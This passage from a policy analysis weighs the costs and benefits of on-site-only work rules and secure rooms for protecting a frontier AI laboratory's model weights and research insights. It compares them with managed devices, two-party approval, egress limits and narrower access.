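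Construction costs matter less than lost productivity. James, writing in the US military journal *Æther*, reports that a SCIF can cost up to twice as much to build as a standard commercial building. If an ordinary building costs $100 million and lasts ten years, the secure version would add at most $10 million a year, whereas each 1% of lost productivity costs the example laboratory $20 million.

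### Losing staff and hiring new ones

Some researchers would leave rather than give up remote work. At Trip.com, 7.2% of the full-time office group quit during the six-month trial, compared with 4.8% of the group that could work from home. If the same gap lasted a year at the example laboratory, about 48 more researchers would leave. If the laboratory lost six months of work with each departure, the lost work would be worth $48 million, and the break-even loss for the general rule would rise from $13.3 billion to $19.7 billion. The trial found the strongest effect among women and no significant effect among men or managers, so a laboratory's losses would depend on the makeup of its staff.

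Studies of real office mandates also find that people leave, particularly those a laboratory would least want to lose. Ding, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Return-to-Office Mandates and the Hidden Cost of Brain Drain*, used online profiles of more than three million workers to examine 54 large American technology and finance companies. After a mandate, turnover rose by 13–14%, with larger increases among highly skilled employees and middle and senior managers. The average vacancy took 63 days to fill, up from 51.

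Van Dijcke, Gunsilius and Wright (2024), in *Return to Office and the Tenure Distribution*, compared Microsoft, Apple and SpaceX with blends of other companies whose workforces had followed a similar pattern but which had not ordered people back. The workforce became more junior at all three. The shift was largest at SpaceX, which required full-time attendance, at up to 5% of the workforce. But it was up to 2% at Apple, which asked for one day a week, and about 1.7% at Microsoft, which asked for half the week. The evidence that stricter rules drive out senior staff in greater numbers therefore comes mainly from SpaceX. All three mandates date from 2022, when technology workers could easily find another job.

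None of these companies gave staff a security reason they might have accepted, such as protecting a model from a hostile state. Researchers at a frontier laboratory might be more willing to comply, and some might prefer an employer that takes theft seriously. But their skills are scarce, and rivals without the rule could easily recruit them.

The intelligence agencies, which have the most experience with secure rooms (SCIFs), worry about recruitment too. MITRE's *The Future of the IC Workplace* (2021) argues that American agencies need to combine SCIF work with telework to compete for the best people. INSA's *New Paper Offers Recommendations to Reimagine SCIF Life* (2023) warns that recruitment will suffer if working conditions do not change. Both are professional opinions, and neither quantifies the loss.

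The vetting that accompanies secure rooms can also narrow hiring. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on the American law and policy site Just Security, cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. An on-site rule alone would not exclude those who already live near the laboratory, but one that copied government clearance requirements might. The article instead recommends vetting in proportion to access, with basic checks for most staff and the greatest scrutiny for the few who could move raw weights. This is much easier if only a few people need to enter the secure room.

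### How the rule could increase risk

An office mandate that employees resent could give some of them a motive to steal. Thiergart and colleagues quote NIST's view that "compelling evidence" shows disgruntled behaviour and conflict at work often precede some kinds of insider crime. At Trip.com, the full-time office group rated their work satisfaction at 7.84 out of 10, compared with 8.19 for those who could work from home. The difference is small, remote work can also cause disaffection, and no study appears to have linked an office mandate to theft.

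Departures create a more direct risk. CERT found that most insider thefts of intellectual property happen within 30 days of the insider leaving, so a mandate that causes dozens of resignations makes theft more likely around each one. The laboratory can reduce this risk by introducing the rule gradually.

People may also find ways around the rule. A researcher who has an idea at night and cannot open the relevant document until morning might keep notes at home or discuss the idea with a colleague on a personal phone. A team might understate its project's sensitivity so that members can keep working on ordinary laptops. These habits would move secrets from monitored systems to places the laboratory does not log. Quick access at approved offices and a room staffed outside normal hours would reduce the temptation, but both add to C.

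Bringing more researchers into one building also brings in more cleaners, caterers and repair staff, which puts more people near the laboratory's secrets. Dean suggests that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to steal important insights from a laboratory with relaxed security. Emanuel and colleagues also found that engineers who sit near their teammates ask a wider range of people for feedback. This is good for their code, but it spreads knowledge that a laboratory may want to keep within a small group.

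These effects do not have to be large to matter. In the example with 1,000 researchers, the rule removes 15% of the risk. Resentment, departures, workarounds and crowding would cancel that benefit if they raised the remaining risk by about 18%. The narrower rule removes only 7.5% of the risk, so an increase of about 8% would be enough. However, that rule affects only 50 people, so it should cause fewer resignations and less crowding.

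### Other ways to spend the money

A laboratory should compare the rule with other security measures as well as with doing nothing. The costs below are again illustrative.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Works best against | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site-only rule for 1,000 researchers | $100 million | Hijacked home devices, impostors | Phones and memory, unless everyone works in secure rooms |
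| On-site-only rule for 50 people with access to weights | $5 million | The same, for weights | Insights known to everyone else |
| Managed devices for 1,000 researchers | $5 million | Malware and copying to personal storage | Photographs of the screen |
| Two-party approval for 50 people | $2 million | Stolen accounts and lone insiders | Collusion, and plausible requests |
| Egress limits on weights | Mainly engineering work at the start | Bulk copying over the network | Insights, and physical removal of disks |
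| Fewer people with access | Work that becomes slower or impossible | Every kind of insider | Attackers can concentrate on those who remain |

The device figure assumes $5,000 a person. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, a forum post, proposes a stricter display-only laptop, with no USB, printer or external screen connections. Such a laptop gives some of a secure room's protection against bulk copying for much less money. The two-party approval figure assumes that each of the 50 people makes five requests a week and that a colleague spends ten minutes on each. That comes to about 42 hours a week, or one researcher's full-time work.

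Reducing the number of people with access probably has the greatest effect. Dean assumes that about 1,000 employees at a leading American company could work with its model weights in late 2024. If 0.5% of employees are compromised, the chance of having at least one compromised person is over 99% in a group of 1,000 and 22% in a group of 50. The real reduction would be smaller, because a foreign service would concentrate on recruiting those 50. Cutting access can also slow research, and the specialists RAND interviewed disagreed about how much to cut.

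Thiergart and colleagues warn that strict egress limits, which restrict what can leave a facility, might also make it infeasible to train one model across several distant data centres. A laboratory that relies on that method would have to redesign its training or accept a looser limit.

These measures also change the value of an on-site rule. If managed devices, approvals and egress limits reduce the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 2% and the other inputs stay the same, the break-even loss for the general rule rises to $33 billion. But the remaining thefts might mostly be photographs and overheard conversations, which a secure room is good at preventing. If that raises s to 50%, the break-even loss is $20 billion. A laboratory should usually put the cheaper measures in place first and then judge the rule by the risk that remains.

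### Everyone, a few people or nobody

A laboratory can't always tell which researcher will have the next valuable idea. If it requires on-site work only for certain projects, someone may make a discovery at home months before a manager thinks of protecting it. A rule for all projects covers the idea from the start and avoids arguments about exceptions. Such a rule is easiest to defend for a laboratory close to automating AI research, where a theft could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

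However, a general rule that relies on ordinary offices would do little to protect ideas. If e is only 10%, the break-even loss rises to $67 billion. Secure rooms for everyone would give better protection, but even with an e of 50%, a 17% productivity loss would put the break-even loss at $45 billion. Defenders of a general rule therefore need to believe that the loss from theft would be very large or that theft is much more likely than assumed, and that the rule would prevent theft rather than just change how it happens.

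A limited rule requires on-site work only for certain tasks, such as administering the servers that hold weights or reading the most valuable training recipes. It inconveniences only a few people, who can receive extra pay and support in return. Thiergart and colleagues' draft similarly reserves its tightest controls for the weight enclaves, but it still requires everyone on the network to work from secure rooms.

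The weakness of a limited rule is that those tasks are hard to separate from other work. Researchers talk to each other, so an insight from the secure room may reach an ordinary chat channel within a week. The laboratory also has to decide what counts as sensitive, and a foreign service can work out which 50 people to target. These problems are manageable for weights, because the laboratory knows where the files are and who can access them. They are more serious for insights, so a limited rule meant to protect insights should cover whole teams and the meetings where they discuss results.

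With a limited rule, a laboratory can also measure the lost productivity before committing. It could assign some teams to a secure room at random, much as Trip.com assigned its staff by birthday, and compare their work after six months. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post for chief information security officers, recommends testing such changes early. For example, a laboratory could record which websites employees use, with their consent, and find replacements before introducing an air gap. These trials would give a much better estimate of C, but theft is too rare for them to measure the effect on it.

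Opponents of on-site-only rules can point out that nobody has shown that such a rule reduces theft at a company, while employee departures after office mandates are well documented. They would rather spend the money on managing devices, requiring approvals and limiting how many people have access, which also protects against insiders in the office. This is good advice for a laboratory that still lets hundreds of people copy its weights.

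It is less convincing once those measures are in place, because they do not stop photographs of screens or attacks on unknown flaws in the gateway. For the 50 people with access to weights, closing those gaps would cost about $5 million a year in the example, or 0.25% of the value of the laboratory's research, and $17 million at the higher productivity loss of 17%.
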